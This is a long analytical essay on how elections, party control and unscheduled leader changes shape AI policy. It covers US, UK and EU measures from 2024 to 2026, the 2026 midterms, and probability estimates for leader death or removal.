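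Smith (2016) likewise found, in *Leader Turnover, Institutions, and Voting at the UN General Assembly*, that a change of leader is most likely to realign a country's votes where the leader depends on a small group. In *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, an interview about her later book with Leeds, Mattes (2023) discussed whether the changes from Barack Obama to Donald Trump to Joe Biden had altered policy as drastically as many people think. She and Leeds conclude in the book that the foreign policies of democracies are more stable than they look.

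This evidence is weaker than the evidence from close elections. A war or an economic collapse can both bring a new group to power and force a new foreign policy, so the new leader may not have caused all of the shift. UN votes are also a limited measure of foreign policy, because a government can change how it votes without changing what it spends or whom it threatens.

The idea is still useful for deciding how much two branches should differ. A victory for Vice President JD Vance in 2028 would keep many of the same groups in power, so a writer should expect more continuity than after a Democratic victory. In China, a successor chosen by the same party elite would probably change less than one who came to power with new backers. Such a change of backers is rare, but this evidence suggests it would matter more in China than in the United States.

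### What changed in Washington after January 2025

The clearest effect of the 2024 US election on AI policy was to end Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Trump revoked it within hours of his inauguration on 20 January 2025, as he had promised during the campaign. Kamala Harris, Biden's vice president, would almost certainly have kept it.

The revocation removed less regulation than the debate over it suggested. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the order regulated AI and cloud companies in only two main ways. It required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, and it would have made cloud companies identify foreign customers who trained large models. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed rules for both but had not finished either.

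Some other work continued under new instructions. In April 2025, the White House replaced Biden's guidance on the government's own use of AI. The new version put more emphasis on rapid adoption, but it kept a chief AI officer in each agency and extra safeguards for high-impact uses.

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. In June 2025, it renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on national security and foreign competitors. CAISI remained the main contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models. A year later, the bill by Obernolte and Trahan would have given it $100 million a year. Harris would probably have kept the original name and a broader focus, but the testing would have continued under either president.

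Export controls on AI chips changed later and less consistently. They build on policy from Trump's first term, when his officials pressed the Netherlands to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Biden restricted sales of advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In its last week, his administration added the "diffusion rule", which limited chip exports to most of the world. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it was dropping the rule.

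The restrictions on China stayed, but the administration kept adjusting them. In April 2025, it began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It relented in July, and in December it decided to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200. By June 2026, Transformer was reporting stricter guidance from the Commerce Department, which required companies headquartered in China to get licences for advanced chips even at sites abroad.

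It is hard to say what Harris would have done, but she would probably have kept some version of the diffusion rule and been less likely to approve H200 sales, which many politicians in both parties opposed. Still, much of the uncertainty about this policy remained after the election. The policy moved in both directions under Trump, so a forecaster who knew only that he had won could not have predicted this sequence.

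### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, the Labour Party replaced the Conservatives after the election of 4 July 2024. The Conservatives had put off AI legislation, while Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government repeated the plan in vaguer words in its first legislative programme, but had not published a bill by the summer of 2025. A returning Conservative government probably would not have published one either, so the change of government probably did not affect AI law in that first year.

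Spending changed faster, but was later partly restored. Four weeks after taking office, Labour shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying that the Conservatives had never set the money aside. In June 2025 the same government promised up to £750 million for an Edinburgh supercomputer. The change of government may have delayed the project by about a year.

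In February 2025, Britain's centre-left Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security. The Trump administration made much the same change to the US institute nearly four months later. Labour's earlier move counts against treating the change as a purely Republican policy.

Ursula von der Leyen's second European Commission took office in December 2024. Ten weeks later, it announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, saying that it foresaw no agreement. In November 2025, it proposed postponing some of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. But it kept preparing to enforce the act. Transformer reports that the Commission appointed a 60-member scientific panel and a 174-member advisory forum in June 2026.

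The turn towards lighter rules would probably have come even without the European election. In 2023, before the vote, von der Leyen had asked Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, for a report on competitiveness, and his report of September 2024 criticised the burden of EU technology rules. But the election produced a more right-wing Parliament, which made it easier to find a majority for deregulation, so it may have brought the change forward.

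Three governments with different politics moved towards growth and security within a few months of each other. One explanation is that they all feared falling behind in AI. But European leaders were also reacting to the new US administration. In Paris in February 2025, Vance warned them against excessive regulation of AI. If that pressure changed their decisions, the US election also affected policy in Brussels and London, and a study of American policy alone would underestimate the election's effects.

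### The turn of 2026

The largest recent change in US policy on frontier models came partway through a presidential term, before the midterm elections. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with a breakthrough ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Trump's officials then argued over how to respond. In late May, Trump withdrew an executive order at the last minute, but he signed it on 2 June.

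The order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough in cyber operations to qualify. The order also says that none of this authorises compulsory licensing.

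Within weeks, the system had become much less voluntary:

- On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them.
- On 26 June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request, instead of releasing it openly as planned. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.
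- On 8 July, news came that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.
- In early August, the administration reportedly finished the framework but did not publish it. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls this a licensing system in all but name. It has obvious reasons to criticise Trump, but a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, came to a similar view. The writer warned when Trump signed the order that it would lead to involuntary preapproval, and the writer's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued by late June that it had.

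Just Security points out that a president can't create compulsory licensing without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The Commerce Department avoided this problem by applying existing export controls to particular models, which made the policy quick to introduce. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that only a law passed by Congress would bind the next administration as well.

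This can be compared with the change of January 2025 on a rough scale, where 0 means no federal review of new models, 1 means that companies report their tests, 2 means that the government examines models before release, and 3 means that a company can't release a model without permission. The revocation of Biden's order moved policy from 1 towards 0. By July 2026, it had moved to somewhere between 2 and 3. On this scale, the shift within Trump's term was at least twice as large as the shift when he took office, and in the opposite direction.

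The administration's conduct changed more than its stated position, and someone who followed only the speeches could have missed most of the change. When the White House presented another executive order and an accord with AI companies on 29 September, the vice president still praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

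### The case that the winner decides

Large policy changes within a presidential term don't show that elections matter less. An election's effect at a given date is the difference between policy under the actual winner and what policy would have been on that date under the loser. The change within a term is the difference between policy on that date and policy at the start of the term. Even when policy changes a lot after an election, it might have ended up in the same place under the loser, or somewhere very different.

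People who think policy depends on who wins can therefore cite much of what happened in 2026 as evidence. Trump chose the officials who fought over the June order. Transformer describes its signing as a victory for his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross over David Sacks, who had tried to stop it. Harris would have had different advisers and might not have been in a public dispute with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had been trying to label a supply-chain risk since February. The choice of export controls, the secrecy and the treatment of individual companies could all have been different.

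Presidents also have unusual freedom over AI policy because Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. A president alone can revoke an order, approve chip sales or stop a model's release. The small effects of party control in American states may therefore be a poor guide to how much a presidential election could change AI policy.

### The case that circumstances decide

The same events can also be used to argue the opposite. Trump campaigned against Biden's order and revoked it on his first day. Less than 17 months later, his own administration was controlling the release of frontier models more tightly than Biden's had. The most plausible reason seems to be a new AI capability. Mythos alarmed security officials, and would have done so under Harris too. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have acted similarly against the model.

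Rivalry with China has had a comparable effect on export controls, which have lasted through three presidential terms and a change of party in both directions. Company interests also persist whoever wins. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and AI developers want few obstacles to releasing their models, so both will lobby any president. Rivalry with China favors restricting chip sales while Nvidia's interests favor allowing them, which may explain why policy on those sales has been so unsteady.

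Caughey and Warshaw studied eight decades of public opinion and policy in American states, as summarised in Political Science Now's *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*. They found that state policy gradually followed public opinion, but changes in party control accounted for only a fraction of that movement. Politicians already in office did much of the adjusting.

Circumstances rarely determine the details of a policy, which weakens this case. A dangerous model creates pressure for a response, but officials still choose between voluntary tests, a public licensing law and private pressure on one company. Who makes that choice matters in scenarios where the details affect what happens next, such as whether the rules survive a change of president.

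### How far apart to put the branches

Which view is more useful depends on the governance outcome being forecast. Suppose that just before the 2024 election, a forecaster treated the race as even and gave Biden's order an illustrative 95% chance of still being in force in March 2025 if Harris won and 5% if Trump won. The election would then account for 81% of the variance in that outcome. If the forecaster also gave an 80% chance under Harris and 50% under Trump that the government would be testing the most capable models before release by the end of 2026, the election would account for about 10% of the variance.

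An election deserves the most weight when the winner can act alone, has made a specific promise and will act soon after taking office. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI executive order met all three conditions, while Labour's promised AI law met only the condition of being a specific promise. Two or more years after an election, new capabilities and other events have had time to push either winner in the same direction.

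The evidence suggests that the probability of a US licensing law by the end of 2030 differs by perhaps 10 to 20 percentage points between a typical Democratic president and a typical Republican one. If the election and the law's passage are both close to even odds, the election explains between 1% and 4% of the variance in whether the law passes. The 10 to 20 point range is a judgement, since no study has measured the effect of elections on AI laws. A writer who assumes a 40-point difference should be able to name the decision that one candidate would make and the other would refuse.

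The last column of the table contains judgements of the same kind. For cancelled or postponed measures, the lag runs to the announcement.

| Event | Change in AI policy | Policy lag | Likely counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour takes office in Britain, July 2024 | Shelves £1.3 billion of computing projects | Four weeks | The Conservatives might have kept the projects; Labour revived the largest within a year |
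| The same | Promises binding rules for frontier developers | No bill after a year | No law in that period under the Conservatives either |
| The same | Gives the AI Safety Institute a new name and a security focus | Seven months | A similar shift is plausible under either party |
| New European Commission, December 2024 | Drops the proposed AI liability law | Ten weeks | Probably the same, since the president stayed and the pressure came earlier |
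| Trump takes office, January 2025 | Revokes Biden's 2023 order | Hours | Harris would have kept the order |
| The same | Drops the diffusion rule on chip exports | Just under four months | Harris would probably have kept a version of it |
| The same | Renames the US AI Safety Institute and redirects it | Four and a half months | Testing continues, with the old name and broader aims |
| The same | Agrees to H200 chip sales to China | Nearly 11 months | Less likely under Harris |
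| Anthropic announces Mythos, April 2026; no election | Sets up early access for the government, then restricts releases | None; about two months after the announcement | Some form of testing under Harris too, perhaps more openly |

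## What changes when AI becomes an election issue

Once voters care about AI, it can affect who wins an election, and the winner can then change AI policy or leave it alone. A simple fork includes only the second effect, because it treats the election as an outside event. Including both changes how much weight the election deserves. The best test so far is the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in which Democrats took both houses of Congress from the Republicans.

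### Three more arrows

Picture the simple fork as three boxes in a row. The left box is the state of AI, including what the systems can do, the accidents they cause and the jobs they replace. The middle box is the election result, and the right box is AI policy. One arrow leads from the result to policy. Another leads directly from the state of AI to policy, since a dangerous model puts pressure on any government. When AI becomes an election issue, the picture needs three more:

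- Convergence is an arrow from the state of AI to both candidates' platforms. If voters of both parties want restraint, both candidates promise it, and the difference between the branches shrinks.
- Anticipation is an arrow that starts from the expected result and reaches policy before the vote. Officials, companies and would-be candidates act on the odds, so part of the change comes early.
- Selection is an arrow from the state of AI to the result. An accident or a wave of layoffs helps one candidate, so the winner and the policy partly share a cause.

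The candidates in *AI 2027* converge in this way, and the treaty that helps its vice president win is a case of selection.

The table applies each effect separately to the earlier example, in which candidate A has a 55% chance of winning. All the figures are invented.

| Effect | A's chance of winning | Licences under A and B | Share of variance | Date of the fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 45% and 25% | 4.3% | November 2028 |
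| Convergence | 55% | 50% and 45% | 0.2% | When public opinion shifts |
| Anticipation | 55% | 47% and 35% | 1.5% | Partly in 2027 and 2028, before the vote |
| Selection, after an AI accident | 80% | 55% and 35% | 2.6% | The day of the accident |

With convergence, the overall chance of licences rises from 36% to 48%. Policy changes a good deal, but knowing who won barely helps to predict it. In the anticipation row, companies that expect A to win accept government testing a year early, and the testing continues whoever wins. This raises the chance of licences mostly under B, because A would have introduced testing anyway.

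The last row takes the accident as given, which avoids the confounding described earlier. The accident makes A's victory more likely but does not change the 20-point difference.

An important issue can also drive the parties apart. If the chance of licences were 65% under A and 15% under B, the election would explain 25% of the variance. So a writer can't assume that more public attention to AI makes the winner matter less.

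### Whether the parties converge

Voters of both parties hold similar views on data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which large majorities, nationally and in every Senate battleground, opposed a new data centre in their community. Most Republicans were also opposed. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, who saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions.

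Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, also became more sceptical of data centres as the vote approached. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) gives other Republican examples. A Trump-backed super PAC, a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums, attacked Democrats for their links to data centres. Florida's attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

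The clearest case of convergence is a Democratic primary in New York in June. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that an industry-backed network spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, while a pro-safety network spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result may have made little difference to how the district's representative votes on AI.

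Across the country, however, Democratic and Republican candidates were far apart on AI regulation. Penta's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* scored them on a scale from −100 (most regulation) to +100 (least). Democrats averaged −31.1 and Republicans +34.1, and the two groups overlapped only slightly.

One reason for the gap is that Republicans who opposed a local data centre mostly voted Republican anyway, so their candidates risked little by ignoring them. Presidents can ignore voters too. Trump's order against state AI laws went against the wishes of voters in both Republican and Democratic states, according to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters*.

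Candidates can also move in the same direction and still hold very different positions. In Texas, Abbott grew more sceptical but still didn't go nearly as far as his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, who wanted an immediate moratorium on new data centres. Hinojosa won, and a forecaster who had labelled both of them sceptics would have missed the difference that mattered most to anyone planning to build there.

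Opinion on data centres is also weak evidence of opinion on frontier models. A voter may object to a data centre's size and its effect on electricity bills but have no view on licences for the models it runs. The polling therefore supports convergence on where companies may build, but is much weaker evidence of convergence on a federal licensing law. There is no strong reason yet to use a smaller difference for that law than the 10 to 20 points suggested in the previous section.

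A single politician could quickly change a party's position on AI. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* cites one analyst's advice to watch for someone who comes to dominate either party by emphasising AI, as Trump did with trade.

### What people did before the vote

Preparations for the midterms began more than a year ahead. Leading the Future, the industry-backed network that opposed Bores, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. Two months later, Bores and the California state senator Scott Wiener, both known for AI safety laws, announced campaigns for the House. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* treats this as the start of the campaign for AI policy.

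Washington law firms expanded their congressional investigations practices during 2026 in case the Democrats won, according to Law360's *Firms Gear Up For Expected Surge In Congressional Probes* (2026). One such firm, WilmerHale, advised companies in a mid-October alert to prepare before any inquiry arrived (*What Companies Need to Know to Prepare for the Next Congress*, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties.

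The Justice Department also prepared, issuing a memo between July and September that argued the president could shield some communications with private parties from Congress. Morrison Foerster's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* (2026) discusses the memo alongside the investigations that Democrats were promising if they won. Preparing for an election result can therefore weaken the eventual winner as well as bring the winner's policies forward.

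Companies started to feel the change of control in the two months between the vote and the new Congress. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) explains that incoming committee chairs can already send letters asking companies to preserve documents, although they can't issue subpoenas until early next year. On 23 November, the incoming speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, promised a wide-ranging investigation of the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists his statement among many others.

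Most of this evidence concerns hearings and documents, and none of these steps changed an AI rule. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) gives the best sign that anticipation may affect the rules themselves. Hashim expects AI companies to soften their opposition to regulation, partly because they are preparing for a Democratic president after 2028, and he thinks this has already begun. If he is right, part of the 2028 election's effect is arriving two years early and will remain even if a Republican wins.

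An election's effect is also harder to measure when companies anticipate the result. Suppose a Democratic House was 85% likely before the vote, companies had adjusted their behaviour in proportion, and the Democrats won. Comparing the week before with the week after would capture only 15% of the full effect. Snowberg and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing the change in share prices by the change in the probability of the result.

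The political calendar can also move a fork. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht advises anyone who wants an AI law to prepare for the months just after the midterms and finish before the presidential primaries end the opportunity. If Leicht is right, the important date for a federal law falls in 2027. A law passed then will be in force in both branches of a timeline that forks in November 2028, unless the next Congress repeals it.

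### Whether AI decided the midterms

The Democrats won the 2026 midterms by a very large margin. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) counted 256 House seats for the Democrats and 169 for the Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44. The Democrats also won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932, according to Franzen's *What the Democratic 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026).

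AI was a prominent issue in the 2026 midterms. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis cited in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all after long Republican control (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). Developers lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, as voters approved 27 that restricted or opposed construction and rejected 13 that would have helped it.

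Polls give very different impressions of how much this mattered:

| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena, October | Most important issue for the vote, in the voter's own words | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres; 22% named the economy |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | 3% chose AI |
| Cygnal, a Republican firm, after the vote | What drove the vote | 1% chose AI, the lowest of the options |
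| NBC exit poll | Whether AI and data centres were a factor | 56% called them a crucial or major one |

The wording explains most of the gap. A voter can call any number of issues a major factor, but can name only one as the most important. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) relies on the "major factor" answers. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, cite the same 56% but point out that more voters called corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war major factors. They conclude that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear.

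Neither kind of question shows how many people changed their vote. If 1% of all voters switched from the Republicans to the Democrats because of AI, the margin would move by 2 points, which is enough to decide only the closest races. The effect could be larger if AI also influenced how people voted on other issues. For example, someone who votes over their electricity bill may blame a data centre for it, but a pollster would still record their main issue as the cost of living.

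The analysts mostly treat AI as a secondary factor. Hashim found that it had not decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. WilmerHale attributes the result to many factors, including AI as a newly prominent one, but doesn't estimate how many races AI decided. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes the view of the technology journalist Casey Newton, who puts high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption first, and calls discontent over AI and the power of technology companies another strong theme. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* gives AI a little more weight, attributing the victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

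### What the campaign money bought

The AI campaign groups' record looks like stronger evidence than the polls. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $27.9 million from groups on the industry's side and $44.4 million from those that favour safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds. Leading the Future made its largest bet on a competitive general-election race in South Carolina, spending $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Tomorrow Together, which supports regulation, won all six of its races, and the similar Guardrails Alliance opposed five candidates, who all lost.

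But Stan reports that most of the Republicans backed by either side lost. If a candidate's position on AI had been decisive, the Republicans with pro-safety money should have done clearly better than those with industry money. The simplest explanation is that party mattered more than AI. In a year like that, a group that mainly opposed Republicans would have had a good record whatever it said about AI.

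We can learn equally little from the industry's successes. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that most of the races in which crypto and AI groups spent money were for safe seats. Their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote.

The midterms thus provide only modest evidence of selection. They may still have a large effect on AI policy, because voters who were thinking about prices and Iran also changed who writes AI laws. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved. With 55 seats, Senate Democrats would need five Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and Trump would have to sign the bill. Hashim thinks the defeat makes Trump more likely to sign, though this is far from certain. A timeline could reasonably branch on whether he does.

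### Will 2028 be an AI election?

Several writers expect AI to dominate the next presidential race. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the race's most important issue. In the *Noema* magazine article *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, Gardels calls it the first "AI election". David Plouffe, who managed Barack Obama's 2008 campaign, has made a similar forecast.

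McGuire's argument starts from AI capabilities doubling about every four months, which gives eight doublings, or roughly a 250-fold increase, between the spring of 2026 and the 2028 election. He expects the resulting job losses, dangerous misuse and surveillance to make AI a personal concern for voters, few of whom like the technology. Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* adds that a defining AI event, good or bad, is likely to have happened by then, and that candidates opposed to AI will emerge in both parties.

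There are good reasons to doubt that AI will become a major election issue. In the *Times* poll, 22% of voters named the economy as their most important issue, more than forty times the share that named AI. AI ranked near the bottom even though capabilities advanced quickly in 2026, so growth in capabilities does not translate directly into votes. McGuire expected the backlash to build against an almost complete lack of federal regulation, but since June the Trump administration has restricted the release of several models, which may relieve some of the pressure. Both McGuire and Gardels are also arguing for particular policies, which gives them a reason to describe the public as ready for those policies.

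AI could decide the election even if it isn't the main issue. Axios expects a few hundred thousand votes in a handful of states to settle the presidency again. In a race that close, an issue that moves 1% of voters can change the winner, whereas in a landslide like 2026 it would change very little. A serious AI accident in October 2028 is therefore a better candidate for a branch point than anything that happened before the midterms.

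Even if AI dominates an election, the effect on the branch weight depends on which governance outcome the scenario tracks. Gardels finds politicians of both parties converging on the idea that the public should own a share of the wealth from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders would take half the stock of the largest AI companies, with voting rights and board seats. Gavin Newsom wants individuals and families to hold the shares. The Republican senator Ted Cruz accepts a public fund but opposes direct government ownership, and Trump has called the idea of public shares interesting.

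Knowing who wins may help little in forecasting whether some public fund exists by 2032. The election would deserve much more weight in forecasting whether the government can block an AI company's decisions from inside the boardroom, because Sanders and Cruz would take the country in opposite directions on that issue.

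## How likely an unscheduled change of leader is

The US president is 80 and China's leader is 73, so either could leave office before the next scheduled transition. A writer can't predict when that would happen, but can estimate the chance that it happens before a given date and compare that with the chance of an election result.

### From a yearly rate to a probability

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. If a leader has the same chance *h* of leaving in each year, the chance of still being in office after *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ. The chance of leaving within *t* years is therefore

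1 − (1 − *h*)ᵗ

If the chance of an unscheduled change of leader is 5% a year, the chance over three years is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. Adding the yearly chances would give 15%, which is slightly too high because a leader who left in the first year can't leave again in the second.

For several leaders, multiply their chances of staying. If these are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₙ, the chance that at least one of them leaves is

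1 − *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ

This assumes the departures are independent. A shared cause, such as a war or pandemic, makes it more likely that several leaders leave office together. If each leader's individual chance of leaving stays the same, a shared cause also slightly lowers the chance that at least one leaves.

### Two leaders and two life tables

Donald Trump turned 80 in June 2026. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses American death rates from 2023, gives a man of 80 a 5.56% chance of dying within a year. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of dying in the 2.13 years from 5 December 2026 to the inauguration on 20 January 2029 would be 11.5%. This is a little low because the risk rises with age, so multiplying the survival chances for each age is more accurate.

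Xi Jinping turned 73 in the same month. The rates for Chinese men come from GeoRank, a statistics website that republishes the United Nations' life tables.

| Leader and age | Time at that age | Chance of dying in a full year | Chance of surviving the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, 80 | 0.52 years | 5.56% | 97.1% |
| Trump, 81 | 1 year | 6.18% | 93.8% |
| Trump, 82 | 0.60 years | 6.84% | 95.8% |
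| Xi, 73 | 0.53 years | 3.50% | 98.1% |
| Xi, 74 | 1 year | 3.86% | 96.1% |
| Xi, 75 | 0.60 years | 4.23% | 97.4% |

Multiplying the three survival chances for each man gives an average American man of Trump's age an 87.3% chance of living until the inauguration, and an average Chinese man of Xi's age a 91.9% chance. Their chances of dying before then are 12.7% and 8.1%. The chance that at least one of two such men dies is 1 − 0.873 × 0.919, or about 20%.

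In any single month, the risk for the older man is only about 0.5% to 0.6%.

### Why leaders are not average men

A life table includes men in nursing homes and men with terminal cancer. Someone who can still do a demanding job at 80 is healthier than the average 80-year-old, and a head of government also always has doctors nearby. The demographer S. Jay Olshansky found in 2011 that 23 of the 34 US presidents who had died of natural causes had lived longer than the life expectancy for men their age at inauguration.

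Holding office may still shorten a leader's life. In 2015, Andrew Olenski, Matthew Abola and Anupam Jena compared elected heads of government in 17 countries with runners-up who never served. After adjusting for age, they found that the winners lived 2.7 years less. Leaders seem to live longer than the public but not as long as other politicians, who are also wealthy and well cared for.

Nationality probably affects a leader's risk of dying less than it affects other people's. In *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018) compared every leader's age with the life expectancy of Swedes at the time, because political elites tend to get the best medical care of their era. On the American life table, a man of Xi's age would have a 6.5% chance of dying by January 2029 instead of 8.1%.

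No study gives the right correction for these two men, but a reasonable guess is that their yearly risk is half to three-quarters of the table's figure. That gives about 7% to 10% for Trump, 4% to 6% for Xi, and 10% to 15% for at least one of them. The unadjusted figures are still useful as upper limits. Trump would become the oldest president in American history in August 2028, so past presidents offer little guidance to his health by then.

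Official medical reports don't settle the matter either, since leaders have strong reasons to hide serious illness.

### How illness leads to removal

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give a political reason for this secrecy. They argue that a leader stays in power by rewarding a group of essential supporters, whom they call the winning coalition. The supporters stay loyal because they expect the rewards to continue, which a dying leader can't promise.

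Suppose a healthy leader is certain to keep a supporter, while there is only a 20% chance that a challenger would. Loyalty then raises the supporter's chance of being kept by 80 percentage points. If the leader has only a 50% chance of living, and a successor would also have a 20% chance of keeping the supporter, a loyal supporter's chance falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%. The advantage of loyalty has halved to 40 points, although the leader is still alive and in charge.

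To test this, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith recorded the cause of death of every leader who died within ten years of leaving office and estimated how the risk of domestic removal changed as death approached. A leader who would die that year of a chronic illness such as cancer faced nearly four times the risk of a healthy leader. For other natural deaths, the risk was about 2.5 times as high. The larger increase for chronic illness fits the theory, because supporters can foresee those deaths.

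Economic growth was higher when a chronically ill leader was close to death, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that sick leaders lose office because they govern badly. The study is limited because the researchers learned who was ill from obituaries and couldn't tell what supporters knew at the time. Losing power may also shorten a person's life, which would produce some of the same pattern.

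The finding means that credible news of a leader's serious illness should raise a scenario writer's estimate of the chance of removal as well as death, especially in an autocracy.

### Base rates from Archigos

Archigos, a data set of national leaders since 1875, records how each one entered and left office. It classes an exit as regular if it followed the country's rules and irregular if it broke them, as in a coup or revolution. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report the share of leaders who left in each way by the size of the winning coalition, which is large in democracies and small in most dictatorships. Across all systems, 14.6% of leaders left irregularly and 7.4% died in office.

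Shares of this kind are not yearly rates. Dividing each by the average time in office gives a rough rate:

| Winning coalition | Irregular exit | Died in office | Average years in office | Irregular exits per year in office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 46.5% | 12.9% | 5.2 | 8.9% |
| Middle | 21.2% | 11.6% | 4.6 | 4.6% |
| Largest | 0.7% | 2.8% | 3.1 | 0.2% |

Archigos counts an exit as regular if the leader leaves by the rules, even if the exit was unscheduled, as when a president resigns under pressure or a prime minister loses a confidence vote. The irregular rate therefore leaves out most unscheduled changes in democracies. The death rates are also too low for the current leaders of the US and China, who are much older than 59, the average age at which leaders in the most democratic group left office.

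In systems with the smallest coalitions, the fitted model also implies that a leader's risk of regular removal falls with time in office, to about a fifth of its first-year level by the 14th year, while the risk of a coup or revolution hardly falls.

### Leaving the White House early

Eight US presidents have died in office, four of natural causes and four by assassination, and Richard Nixon resigned. Those nine early exits in almost 238 years amount to 3.8% a year. At that rate, the chance of another by January 2029 is about 8%.

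No president has left early since Nixon in August 1974. If the true rate were still 3.8% a year, a gap this long would have about a 13% chance of happening, so it could be luck. Better medicine and security are a more likely explanation, but Trump's age raises his risk. The risk of assassination is also not negligible, as a gunman's bullet hit Trump's ear in July 2024, during the election campaign. Four presidents were assassinated in 238 years, a rate of 1.7% a year. Since none has been killed since 1963, an estimate of 0.5% to 1.5% a year seems fair.

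The midterms have changed the prospects for impeachment. The House can impeach a president by a simple majority, and Political Wire's *Why a Third Impeachment Could Be Different* (2026) counts at least 260 Democrats in the House that meets in January 2027. Bitecofer (2026) points out in *Why Trump Can't Be Impeached (Yet)* that this is the easy part. Impeachment is only a formal accusation, and the president stays in office unless two-thirds of the senators present vote to convict.

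If all 100 senators attend, conviction takes 67 votes. With 55 Democrats, 12 Republicans would have to join them, or about a quarter of the party's senators. *Trump Just Lost His Impeachment Shield* (Crawford, 2026) put the number at 11 because, in November, the undecided races could still have added one more Democrat. Absences lower the threshold slightly, so if six Republicans stayed away, 63 votes would be enough.

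Crawford argues that conviction is less far-fetched than it was. Republican senators used to fear that Trump would back a rival in their next primary, but that threat is weaker after such a heavy defeat. Conviction would also make JD Vance president, so Republicans would keep the White House.

Past impeachments suggest that removal is unlikely. The House has impeached presidents four times, and the Senate has never convicted one. The closest modern case was Trump's second trial, in February 2021, when seven Republicans voted to convict and the total fell ten votes short. At least five of those seven will have left the Senate by January, including Susan Collins, whose Maine seat the Democrats have just won.

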